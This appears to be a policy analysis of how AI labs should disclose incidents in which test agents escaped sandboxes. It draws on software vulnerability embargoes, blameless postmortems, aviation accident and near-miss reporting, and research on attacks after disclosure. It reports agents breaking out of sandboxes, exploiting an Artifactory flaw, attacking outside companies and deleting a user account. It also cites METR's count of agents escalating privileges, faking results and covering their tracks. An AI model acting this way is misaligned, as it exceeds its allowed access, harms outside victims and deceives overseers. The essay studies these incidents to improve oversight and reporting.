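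According to Digital Trends, Intel defended not telling the government about the flaws by saying that it had no sign of anyone exploiting them and didn't believe they could affect industrial control systems. That is a reasonable argument that there was no emergency, but it doesn't address whether other defenders needed time to prepare. In a letter quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *House and Senate Leaders Request Follow Up on Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities* (2018), Thune and Representative Greg Walden wrote that some companies have to test patches extensively before applying them, and that late notice can significantly increase their risk.

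In the fairest assessment, Manion called the process "reasonably successful" because competing companies had cooperated and protected many users at once. But he thought they had arguably worried too much about leaks. He knew of only a few in 30 years of notifying outsiders. Many organisations were caught by surprise and struggled to understand the problem. One rushed Windows update accidentally let any user take complete control of a computer, and others stopped some machines from starting. Manion would have told more organisations earlier, and argued that an embargo with many participants should be shorter.

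Google Project Zero, by contrast, does not share its reports with third parties by default, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. Schneier, in *The Effects of the Spectre and Meltdown Vulnerabilities*, also thought that secrecy is much harder when many companies are involved in fixing a processor. Both views favour a short embargo, no matter how many parties are included.

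The labs that Irregular alerted in July 2026 also shared a secret, but they had no common publication date. They had less reason to wait, because closing an open internet connection did not require the months of joint engineering that the companies needed in 2017 to build a remedy.

### Where the comparison with a containment failure breaks down

Coordinated disclosure fits a containment failure well when the agent has used a flaw in someone else's product. When OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to JFrog on 6 July, it was in the same position as anyone else who reports a flaw. Other companies ran the same software and needed time to install a fix. OpenAI named the product 22 days later. CERT/CC's limit would have allowed secrecy until 20 August, and Project Zero's basic deadline until 4 October. But an AI agent had found this flaw, and the kernel developers' experience suggests that other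 people's agents might soon find it too. An embargo of two to four weeks is therefore easier to defend than a three-month one.

OpenAI's agents had also already exploited the flaw. Google's seven-day limit for flaws under active exploitation assumes an attacker whom the finder can't stop, but a lab can stop its own agents. If it does, it has a better claim to the longer period. OpenAI's claim was weak because it resumed its tests the next day.

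The comparison is much less useful when the fault is the model's tendency to act in a certain way. In Anthropic's replays, for example, Claude Mythos 5 often went outside its sandbox despite signs that the internet was real. No patch reliably removes such a tendency. A lab can retrain the model or restrict its access, but it then has to test whether the behaviour has become rarer, and by how much. An embargo that lasted until a complete fix could last as long as the model was in use.

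Software security offers little support for waiting that long. Manion noted that only new processors would fully fix most of the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, yet the companies planned to publish once they had partial remedies. Google Project Zero publishes the details when a vendor refuses to fix a flaw. CERT/CC allows extra time for difficult changes, and a lab could cite that exception, but it supports only a later disclosure date. Meanwhile, companies that use the model can limit its network access or withhold passwords from it if they know about the tendency. The lab has better grounds for holding back a prompt that reliably triggers the behaviour, because that is closer to a working exploit.

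Another difference is that an ordinary finder can publish against the vendor's wishes, whereas a lab that discovers its own agents have attacked someone is both the finder and the source of the harm. The lab holds most of the evidence, stands to be embarrassed by it, and chooses when to publish. Google's researchers stopped letting vendors choose the date because the results were poor, and a lab has at least as much reason to delay, as OpenAI's silence about the wiki episode suggests.

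Google has a milder conflict of interest when Project Zero finds flaws in Google's own products. Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), argued that Google isn't neutral because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors. He noted that half the flaws first listed under the 2025 policy were in Google products, and said the team's credibility depended on treating those flaws the same as any others. Project Zero's public list helps because anyone can check whether the deadlines are kept. Labs have no equivalent list for incidents they are still investigating.

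Software security does have a rule for organisations that cause harm themselves, which fits a lab's position more closely than the rules for finders do. Under Openwall's policy, a member of the Linux list that leaks a secret must urgently tell the list and the person who reported the flaw, without waiting to investigate. It must then investigate and report the exact extent of the leak and how it will prevent another.

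Finally, an embargo normally protects people whom nobody has attacked yet, but after a containment failure there may already be a victim with stolen passwords to replace. Intel could say that it knew of no attacks, but from 20 July OpenAI could not. A lab can warn the victim privately without breaking an embargo. CERT/CC already shares unpublished flaws with trusted people who can help and with operators of critical infrastructure at risk. But the victim may have customers to warn, so the lab shouldn't insist that the victim stay silent before telling it what happened.

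### What an embargo can cover

An embargo can reasonably cover the details of a flaw that other people still have to fix, especially working attack code and the exact steps the agent took. It can also cover weaknesses in a victim's systems until the victim has fixed them. In both cases the lab should set an end date at the start, because otherwise the public has to wait until the slowest participant is ready.

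Whether an embargo should cover the product's name is harder to decide. Project Zero names products within about a week, reasoning that all complex software has flaws and attackers learn little from hearing of one more. Attackers would learn more from an incident report that named the product, because they would also know that the flaw was good enough to let an agent out of a sandbox. Leaving Artifactory unnamed at first was sensible for a short time, but it meant the product's other users couldn't tell from OpenAI's statement that they should take care.

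The case for secrecy does not extend to the incident itself, because attackers gain very little from learning when it happened, which model was involved, whether the incident reached outsiders and whether the model's access has ended. Security teams already separate a warning from the means of attack. The Linux list requires finders to publish enough detail on the agreed date for others to fix the flaw, but encourages them to post any separate attack code within the following 1 to 30 days. Kernel developers ask finders to make the report public but share the reproducer privately. In early July, OpenAI could have disclosed that its agents had taken over an internal service and that it had reported a flaw to the vendor, without naming the product or explaining how the attack worked.

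## What do postmortems and accident investigations teach about candid reporting?

An embargo policy sets how long a lab may withhold a technical detail, but it gives staff no reason to be frank about their own mistakes. Engineers who run large internet services and investigators of air accidents have both spent decades on that problem. Both assume that people admit more when they aren't punished for it, but they differ over who should hear the admission and how much protection it should receive.

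### Blameless postmortems

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, write a postmortem after a serious failure. According to Google's *Postmortem Culture*, it records the incident, its impact, what people did about it, its causes and the actions that should prevent a repeat. Google teaches the format with an invented example, which Medrano Llama (2022) used in a conference talk. A search service for Shakespeare's works goes down for 66 minutes after the discovery of a new sonnet and loses an estimated 1.21 billion queries. The engineers trace the failure to exceptionally high load combined with a resource leak. Their postmortem also has a timeline, lists of what went well and what went badly, and repairs with an owner for each. It also lists where the team got lucky, a practice labs could usefully borrow. AISI's admission of its narrow margins came close to such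 a list.

People writing a "blameless" postmortem look for contributing causes without accusing any person or team, and assume that everyone meant well and acted sensibly on the information they had. Google argues that people who expect punishment stop reporting problems, so the same failures happen again. In 2014 one of its engineers told a company-wide meeting how his own software release had taken down a critical service. He had reversed the release within four minutes, and he received two bonuses and a round of applause. Google credits this culture with reducing its outages, but it offers no comparison with companies that do assign blame.

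Google's teams also decide in advance which events require a postmortem. These usually include any loss of data, intervention by an on-call engineer, and a failure of monitoring. By that standard, OpenAI would have had to write an internal postmortem after responders took the package service offline on 5 July, whether or not anyone outside the company had been harmed. Google holds that "an unreviewed postmortem might as well never have existed", and its senior engineers check each draft for missing data, incomplete estimates of impact and shallow explanations.

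Blameless postmortems can protect managers and firms as well as engineers. They move attention from the person who made the last mistake to the process around that person, but somebody designed that process and decided how much to spend on it. The statement "monitoring did not cover these tests" blames nobody, but it also omits who chose to run the tests without monitoring and what they knew at the time. This matters less inside a company, where readers can ask. Customers and victims who read a published version can't. Unlike an engineer, a company may also face no penalty other than public blame.

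A blameless postmortem can still be specific about mistakes. In *Is your "blameless" culture really blameless?*, Tom urges engineers to discuss mistakes and look for the reasons behind them. A public report can leave out the names of junior staff and still identify the decision, the level at which it was made and the reasons for it. Anthropic, which has appealed to blameless postmortem culture, did this in September when it wrote that releasing the version of Mythos 5 trained without certain exercises was probably a mistake. Readers learned what the company had chosen and why, without any individual suffering for it.

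### Accident investigation

Aviation uses separate systems for accidents and for near misses. The rules for accidents come from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the sole aim of an Annex 13 investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability.

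The country in charge of an accident investigation must send ICAO a preliminary report within 30 days, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and may keep it confidential. It should publish a final report within 12 months if possible. If it can't, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident describing its progress and any safety problems it has found. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes Annex 13 as requiring countries to send anything that directly affects safety "as soon as the information is available", so they can't hold back urgent warnings until either report is ready.

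In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates every civil aviation accident. After about a month, it publishes a preliminary report that contains only facts. The NTSB's *Media Resources* asks journalists not to use those facts to speculate about the cause, because investigators have gathered only part of the evidence. Once they have the rest, the board opens a public file of interview transcripts, laboratory reports and other documents. It then publishes its analysis and a finding of probable cause. The board aims to finish within 12 to 24 months, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, and handles about 1,200 aviation cases a year.

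If Anthropic had separated facts from analysis in the same way, it would not have published the July explanation that it later withdrew. The NTSB's timetable would suit labs less well. Crash investigators may have to recover wreckage and test metal, whereas most of the evidence of an agent's behaviour is already in logs and transcripts. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report 36 days after its first disclosure. Labs also replace their models so often that a final report two years later might describe a model that nobody uses.

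The law enforces the separation from liability. Federal regulations, reproduced in FindLaw's *Nature of investigation*, describe NTSB investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties". The U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board accident report in a civil suit for damages arising from that accident. In practice, courts admit the factual portions at most, according to the legal guide *What Information From an NTSB Report Is Admissible Evidence in Court*. Victims can still sue and prove the same facts with other evidence, but they can't put the board's opinion of the cause in front of a jury. A lab that publishes its own postmortem has no equivalent protection, so a plaintiff could try to use every admission in it.

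The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates. It makes manufacturers and airlines "parties" to an investigation because they know their own machines best. Each must sign a form agreeing not to withhold relevant information, but companies don't always keep that promise. After TWA Flight 800, a Boeing 747, exploded in 1996, Boeing told investigators that it had no studies that would settle whether fuel vapour could have caused the explosion. It later emerged that the company had withheld a study of vapour in the centre fuel tanks of military 747s. The Rand Corporation, a research organisation, reviewed the party system for the NTSB and in 2000 still judged it essential, because the companies held information that nobody else could provide. Outside investigators at an AI lab are even more dependent on the company, since they usually work there by invitation and without legal authority.

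The NTSB's rule that only the board may release information about an investigation would do harm if labs copied it. The board can expel a party that breaks the rule, which prevents confusion when an independent agency is in charge. Among labs, however, the rule would have stopped Hugging Face from publishing before OpenAI did. A victim should be able to report an attack itself, without having to leave that to the company whose agent attacked it.

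### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. NASA (2021) recounted these events in a talk on how its aviation safety reporting system might apply to cybersecurity.

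The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by creating a reporting programme and asking NASA to run it, because it had concluded that people would report more to an agency with no power to punish them. The programme, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976. It is voluntary and open to anyone, though most reports come from pilots, cabin crew, controllers and mechanics.

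According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then removes anything that could identify the people involved, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroys the original. To avoid conflicts of interest, NASA bars its analysts from working for the FAA or an airline. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

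In return for the report, the FAA gives up some of its power to punish. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine them or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or reveal a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
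- The person reported to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The protection is narrow. The FAA can't use the report itself in an enforcement case, but it can investigate the same event if it learns of it another way. Reports of crimes and accidents aren't confidential, and NASA passes them to the authorities with the names attached. The "should have known" wording, which New York's rule for AI developers lacks, gives people no advantage for failing to look.

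The system began with about 400 reports a month and received 106,087 in 2023. By its fiftieth anniversary it had received more than 2.3 million, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), and monthly intake now generally exceeds 10,000, though it was 8,846 in February 2026. NASA has used the reports to send more than 8,150 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It can't order recipients to act on the alerts, but they often do, sometimes with changes as small as painting a larger cross on a confusing piece of pavement at Los Angeles airport. NASA also credits the system with considerable influence on the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which restricts non-essential activity during critical parts of a flight.

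These numbers don't measure how dangerous flying is. Nobody investigates most of the reports, and the FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far an aircraft dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from flight recorder data. People also vary in how willing they are to report. Intake fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic had grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that flying suddenly became safer. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, which makes it even more selective. The FAA therefore advises against using the system to measure trends, but considers it very effective for spotting hazards, such as a misleading runway sign, which a single report can reveal.

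### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to bring accident investigation to computer security. In 2021, President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board, loosely modeled on the NTSB (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*). Its members, government officials and private experts, reviewed major incidents and recommended changes. The board's reviews included Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used piece of software; the hacking group Lapsus$; and the 2023 theft of email from Microsoft's Exchange service (Gizmodo, *Trump's DHS Guts Board Investigating Chinese Hacking Group Salt Typhoon*).

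The Microsoft review is the best example of what such a board can add, because it disclosed two things Microsoft had little reason to volunteer. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the attackers got a crucial signing key, but the board found that the company did not know how they got it. Microsoft corrected its account in March 2024, after the board repeatedly asked whether it would. The board also concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion.

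Critics objected that the board's private-sector members kept their jobs, so some worked for competitors or suppliers of the companies under review. Chris Krebs, for example, served on it while at the security company SentinelOne. Herr (2024) told a Senate committee that the board should be designed to avoid conflicts of interest from both industry and government. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Dmitri Alperovitch, a former member, wanted an independent body with full-time members. The board's Microsoft report was still harsh. Part-time industry members may be a greater problem when the board chooses which incidents to review, because outsiders can judge a published report but can't easily see why the board passed over another incident.

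In January 2025 the acting head of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Cybersecurity Dive. At the time, the board was investigating how the Chinese group Salt Typhoon had broken into nine American telecommunications companies. A dismissed member said the board had taken a few years to settle on an investigation process, and a former member expected any successors to start from scratch, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025).

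The cyber board's seats were still empty in November 2026, when a series of technology outages hit Microsoft, the FAA and others. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the affected institutions largely investigated themselves. Members of Congress have proposed replacements that would also cover AI, in a September bill (Johnson, 2026, *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*) and a bipartisan November bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*). An executive order created the first board and a memo emptied it, so a successor would be safer if Congress created it by statute.

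### Why a lab might keep quiet

A pilot who reports a near miss usually risks little beyond action by the FAA. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* argues that near misses are easier to learn from than accidents partly because most of them create no liability. This is less often true of near misses involving AI agents. An agent that gets into someone else's computer may have broken the law on its operator's behalf even if it does no damage, and the computer's owner may sue.

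Lawyers can therefore have good reasons to advise silence. In American law, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court when their purpose is legal advice. A company that investigates an incident through its lawyers may fear losing some of that protection if it publishes the findings. After the July breach, state attorneys general had told OpenAI to preserve its records, so its staff knew that others might read what they wrote. Such fears could explain the resistance that Reuters' sources attributed to legal advisers, and that OpenAI denied.

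Investors and customers may also punish a lab for what it discloses, and rivals gain if it is the only one to disclose anything. Anthropic kept looking after its first account and found a fourth intrusion to disclose. A lab that searched less would have found less, and might look safer to someone comparing headlines. Airlines face some of the same temptation to withhold information, but regulators and the NTSB will learn about a crash whatever the airline prefers, whereas nobody outside a lab can see an agent take over an internal server.

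Some labs also influence how much the law makes them disclose. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, said that the version his colleagues first passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the July breach, and he blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker final text (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, TIME). Bores was defending his own bill. OpenAI later asked California to widen its law, which suggests that a company's view of disclosure can change after a public incident.

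There is good evidence that many events stay inside the labs. An OpenAI employee told TIME anonymously that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while", and that models had broken out of sandboxes before. Booth also notes that OpenAI revealed on 20 July, a day before admitting its role in the Hugging Face breach, that it had shut down another internal deployment after a model escaped its sandbox. One employee's remark can't establish how many incidents there were or how serious they were.

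Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026. METR documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The incidents included agents escaping sandboxes, giving themselves extra privileges, faking results and trying to cover their tracks. METR rated each incident by how far the agent overstepped its limits and how much it tried to deceive people. It concluded that agents facing hard tasks routinely overstepped their limits or tried to deceive people, but it knew of none that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power.

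METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that the 44 incidents came from public documents such as system cards, from private reports by the companies, and from cheating in METR's own tests. So not all of them were secret, and many were not containment failures. The private reports include only incidents that a company noticed and chose to share. Like the aviation reports, the collection is good evidence that certain hazards exist but poor evidence of how common they are, and it would be a mistake to use it to rank the four companies.

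A lab may also fail to report an escape because it never detected it. The employee who spoke to TIME said that OpenAI carefully monitored agents doing internal work but, by default, did not monitor models undergoing evaluation. If reporting escapes hurts a lab, the lab also has less reason to install monitoring that would detect them.

### Which protections suit a few rival labs?

AI labs need a confidential system for reporting near misses. The case of OpenAI's message board closely resembles that of TWA 514. OpenAI staff knew about the board in late May, but other labs heard nothing until July. A private warning in between might have led Anthropic to start its search weeks earlier. The warning could have advised other labs to check what their sandboxes could reach without describing the route out.

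The anonymity that protects pilots would not carry over easily to AI labs, however. Each ASRS reporter is one of tens of thousands. There are only a handful of labs, so a report that mentions the type of model, the test and the month may identify its source to anyone in the field. Labs would have to rely instead on rules about what recipients may do with a report, much as members of the Linux security list do.

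A lab would also gain less from reporting than a pilot does. The FAA can let a pilot who reports keep their licence, on which their livelihood may depend. A lab has no licence to lose, and the state AI laws do not require it to report most containment failures, so a promise to waive fines would save it very little. The lab's main fears are lawsuits and lost customers, and a regulator can't waive either. Near-miss reporting might therefore have to be compulsory for companies, with the details kept confidential for a fixed period, and voluntary only for individual staff.

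Labs could do better than aviation in one respect, because they can attach a transcript to a report, while pilots report from memory. Labs also have far more runs than any airline has flights, and their monitoring software could flag possible near misses for people to review, so reporting would not depend on someone deciding to fill in a form. The hard part would be choosing a threshold for flagging. The first pass of Anthropic's wider search flagged millions of transcripts, far more than any outside body could read.

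Any such protection should keep aviation's exclusions. A break-in at another company is closer to an accident than to a near miss, and confidentiality must not delay warning the victim. The protection also should not cover a lab that already knew about the fault, as OpenAI did when it restarted its tests in July.

Whistleblower protection, which bars an employer from retaliating against staff who report a danger, suits a small industry better because it doesn't depend on having many other people filing reports. Employees at AI labs are already an important source. Insiders helped Reuters report the wiki episode, and TIME's source also spoke on condition of anonymity. Without a protected channel, they have to choose between staying silent and going to the press, and a journalist may not be able to judge the technical details or withhold a dangerous one. California's SB 53 protects some whistleblowers,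 but it concentrates on catastrophic risk, so an engineer who reported a minor escape might not qualify. An individual also tends to know only part of what happened. Neither the OpenAI team that saw the agents' messages in May nor the responders who handled the July outage could have written the full account alone.

Limiting the use of reports in court would address the lawyers' objection most directly, but the NTSB's rule protects the work of an independent agency. If Congress protected a lab's own report in the same way, the lab could put its most damaging facts there and make them harder for victims to use. A narrower rule would keep a lab's analysis of causes and its planned improvements out of damages suits but leave the transcripts, logs and dates available to both sides. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs, since plaintiffs generally can't use a company's later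 repairs to prove that it was negligent. Under the narrower rule, Anthropic could have explained its training mistake with less legal risk, and the company whose user account Opus 4.7 deleted could still have used the transcript to prove the deletion.

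## Does a detailed report help attackers more than it helps the field?

Even with legal protection, labs would still have a reason to withhold details, because attackers might use them. The strength of that reason depends on the detail. Explaining an unpatched flaw, for example, is much more likely to help attackers than admitting that staff misjudged an alert.

### Weighing a single detail

On security grounds alone, a lab should publish a detail if

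*N × p × C > A × T × u*

The left side is the harm that publication avoids, and the right side is the harm it adds.

- *N* is the number of other organisations with the same fault.
- *p* is the probability that one of them fixes the fault because of the published detail.
- *C* is the expected cost that each fix prevents, meaning the cost of an incident multiplied by the chance that the organisation would otherwise have one.
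- *A* is the number of attackers who lack the detail and would get it from the report.
- *T* is the number of targets still exposed when those attackers can act.
- *u* is how useful the detail is to them, measured as the extra damage to expect from each attacker at each exposed target.

We can apply this to two details of what happened at OpenAI. On 27 June, its responders let a test run continue after an alert, and on 6 July, OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to the software's vendor. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the calculation works.

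| Detail | *N* | *p* | *C* | Harm avoided | *A* | *T* | *u* | Harm added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the flaw works, before a fix exists | 5,000 | 0.05 | $20,000 | $5 million | 200 | 4,750 | $50 | $47.5 million |
| How the flaw works, after most users have installed the fix | 500 | 0.3 | $20,000 | $3 million | 50 | 350 | $50 | $0.9 million |
| The missed alert | 20 | 0.1 | $1 million | $2 million | 1,000 | 18 | $5 | $0.09 million |

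If only 5% of users switch the product off before a fix exists, nearly everyone stays exposed and publication does over nine times as much harm as good. Once a fix is out, publication does more good than harm, because the remaining users can install the fix and many attackers have already worked out the flaw by studying it. Attackers would learn little from the missed alert except that the lab was slow to stop a suspicious run, while other labs could use it to check their own rules for escalating alerts. The detail would have to be more than 20 times as useful to attackers before withholding it made sense.

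*A* and *u* are the hardest numbers to estimate, and the lab has an interest in overestimating them because it suffers the embarrassment of publication while other organisations get most of the benefit.

The inequality also leaves out every benefit except security. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set the same limit on their framework for judging whether published research helps attackers or defenders more. They count the ability to hold labs accountable as a separate benefit of openness, and accept that such benefits can justify publication even when security alone would not.

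### Attacks before and after disclosure

Researchers have measured how disclosure changes the number of attacks on ordinary software, though mostly before AI could write exploits. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, used records the security company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They looked for malicious files that exploited known flaws and checked whether anyone had downloaded them before the flaws became public.

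One study found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which were not previously known to have been zero-days. The attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, usually against few targets. For 15 of the 18 flaws, attackers reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers studied. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between two and 100,000.

The size of that jump is uncertain because the researchers counted downloads before disclosure and antivirus detections afterwards. Antivirus companies also write new detection rules once a flaw is public, so they catch more attacks. A large rise in attacks is still plausible, because a few attackers had been keeping a valuable flaw secret and after disclosure anyone could copy them. Bilge and Dumitras note that supporters of full disclosure expect more attacks and count on them to make vendors release patches faster.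 Supporters and opponents disagree about whether faster patches are worth the extra attacks.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure*, explain why theory can't settle this. In their model, an attacker pays a fixed cost to get working attack code and attacks if the expected gains exceed that cost. Publication makes more attackers aware of a flaw and lowers the cost of the code, but it also leads users to protect themselves, which lowers the gains. A patch protects the users who install it but also shows attackers what was wrong.

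To find out which effects dominate, they used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so any attempt to exploit a flaw was an attack. They tracked 328 flaws during nine short periods between November 2002 and December 2003. Publishing a flaw without a patch added about 0.74 attacks per computer per day, compared with keeping it secret. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks by about 0.48 per computer per day. Patching a secret flaw seemed to add about 0.25, though the margin of error was nearly as large as the effect.

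The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. Attackers were apparently learning from the patches. These estimates are rough, since only 44 of the flaws drew any attacks, and in one of the researchers' other statistical models, patched flaws drew more attacks than public, unpatched ones. Honeypots also can't capture attacks aimed at a particular organisation.

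The effect on vendors is clearer. In earlier work summarised by Arora and colleagues, Arora, Telang and other co-authors found that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner. They also concluded from a theoretical model that neither secrecy nor instant publication was best, and that whoever sets the rules could use a disclosure deadline to push vendors.

A later comparison, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, found that attacks started sooner and spread to more targets after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. According to a Temple University course summary of the research, the total volume of attacks did not change. If so, full disclosure shifts attacks earlier, when fewer users have installed a patch.

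Secrecy is more useful if nobody else is likely to find the flaw. The Rand Corporation got rare access to more than 200 zero-days (*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities*, 2017). According to CyberScoop, other people had found only 0.87% of them after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw stayed secret and usable for 6.9 years.

On those figures, a lab could keep a flaw quiet for three months and someone else would almost never make it public first. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* similarly concluded that, for governments that stockpile flaws, the benefits of prompt disclosure might be relatively low. It also warned that the collection was small and might not be typical. Rand measured how often the flaws became public, so its figures leave out cases where a rival found the same flaw and kept it secret.

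### Exploits written with AI

Different people now find the same flaw far more often. Lang (2026), an engineer at the Linux company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using language models were finding the same issue within the embargo period. In a reply to Lang, Douglas Bagnall (2026) of Samba, a file-sharing project, estimated that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security bugs were reported more than once. His estimate isn't directly comparable with Rand's 0.87%, because he gave no time limit and Rand studied flaws that skilled people had chosen to hide, but the gap is wide enough that a lab can't rely on the 2017 figures.

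In another example, one of OpenAI's own agents took full control of the machine that hosted its sandbox on 9 July, and a second agent independently did the same later that night. Both used the same unreleased model, so the episode is only weak evidence about other models. But it suggests that anyone with access to that model, or an equally capable one, could find the same weakness without reading about it.

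Attackers can also work faster from a patch. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes three cases from Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare. After the widely used web framework React received several security patches, Anand compared the old and new code and built a working exploit with a language model in half an hour. This used to take experienced people days. When he reported a flaw in an online shop, he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. In the third case, a researcher had agreed a five-day embargo with Linux distributions, but it collapsed within hours because other people had found and published the same class of flaw. No distribution had a patch ready. Anand chose these cases to make an argument, so they show what is possible but may not be typical.

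Google's figures cover many more attacks. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time between a patch's release and the flaw's exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 to −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* explains that a negative figure means attackers routinely exploit flaws before a patch exists.

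This trend doesn't show that publication has become more dangerous, though people often treat it as a reason for more secrecy. An attacker who exploits a flaw a week before the patch didn't learn about it from the advisory released with the patch. For the most skilled attackers, the figures suggest that *A* has shrunk, because more of them already have the information a report would contain.

Less skilled attackers are a bigger concern. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a "Goldilocks zone" of people who could use a published detail but could not discover it themselves. AI adds beginners to this group by helping them turn an explanation into working code, and removes more experienced people from it by helping them find the flaw on their own. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much the report explains, since beginners gain most from precise steps.

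Most published flaws still don't lead to known attacks. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, which sells security products, puts the share exploited in 2025 at 0.8%, up from less than 0.1% in 2022. The number of newly disclosed serious flaws with confirmed exploitation rose from 71 to 146 in a year. The median time before an exploited flaw entered the US government's list of such flaws fell from 8.5 days to five. But a flaw in an incident report is more dangerous than a typical one because an agent has already exploited it.

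Given the newer evidence, whether a fix is available matters more for a lab than how many days have passed since discovery. Bagnall argues that patching at the same time matters more now that language models can build an exploit from a patch or an announcement. Explaining a flaw before users can fix it is riskier than it was in 2006. Withholding the explanation long after the fix is released achieves less than it used to, because an attacker with a language model can reconstruct it from the patch.

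### What OpenAI's disclosure led to

The best evidence that disclosure helps the field is that OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic writes that it looked in particular for what OpenAI had described, a model reaching the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed. After finding its own incidents, it encouraged other labs to do similar reviews. It also told Irregular, which two days later informed OpenAI of a second incident involving one of OpenAI's models. Within about a week, OpenAI's disclosure had led to the discovery of intrusions at several organisations.

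This is hard to explain as a coincidence, since Anthropic had overlooked its own incidents for months. Hugging Face's notice of 16 July, which blamed an unidentified AI agent, apparently had no such effect. The new information on 21 July was that the agents had come from a lab's own safety tests, which other labs were also running.

But this is evidence for admitting an incident promptly, not for publishing technical detail. OpenAI's first statement didn't name the flawed product or explain how the agents had exploited it. Anthropic's models had got out through a connection that was open all along, so a full account of the Artifactory flaw would not have helped Anthropic find its own problem. The useful information was that agents under test had reached the internet and attacked a real company, and knowing that gives an attacker almost no help.

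We can't tell from a single chain how often disclosure has this effect. Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern". The labs weren't independent cases either. All four of Anthropic's incidents arose in environments built by one contractor, and The Next Web called them a supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. *N* was larger than usual because several labs had bought tests from the same company. A fault in software that one lab had written for itself might not have existed elsewhere.

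AISI's incident is a reason for caution about *p*. Its agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure, using internet access that AISI had granted them. The disclosure had not led AISI to withdraw that access in time. Four days is short, and AISI may have seen little resemblance between its deliberate decision to grant access and a break-out through an unknown flaw. Without helping attackers, OpenAI could also have described the assumption that failed, which was that agents would use their access only for its intended purpose. This might have made its statement more useful to AISI.

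### Does AI research differ from software flaws?

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote in response to a dispute that began in February 2019, when OpenAI delayed the full release of its text-generating model GPT-2 because people might misuse it. OpenAI called the delay an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from software security, and its critics also borrowed from that field. A University of Washington team that had built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, argued that malicious people could easily build their own and that defenders needed to study the threat. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, argued similarly for openness. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced GPT-2 to show that withholding it was futile.

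Shevlane and Dafoe replied that these arguments depend on features of software that AI may lack. A vendor can often write a patch in weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users' computers install it automatically. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. Publishing a software flaw therefore tends to favour defenders, at least once the vendor has had time to act.

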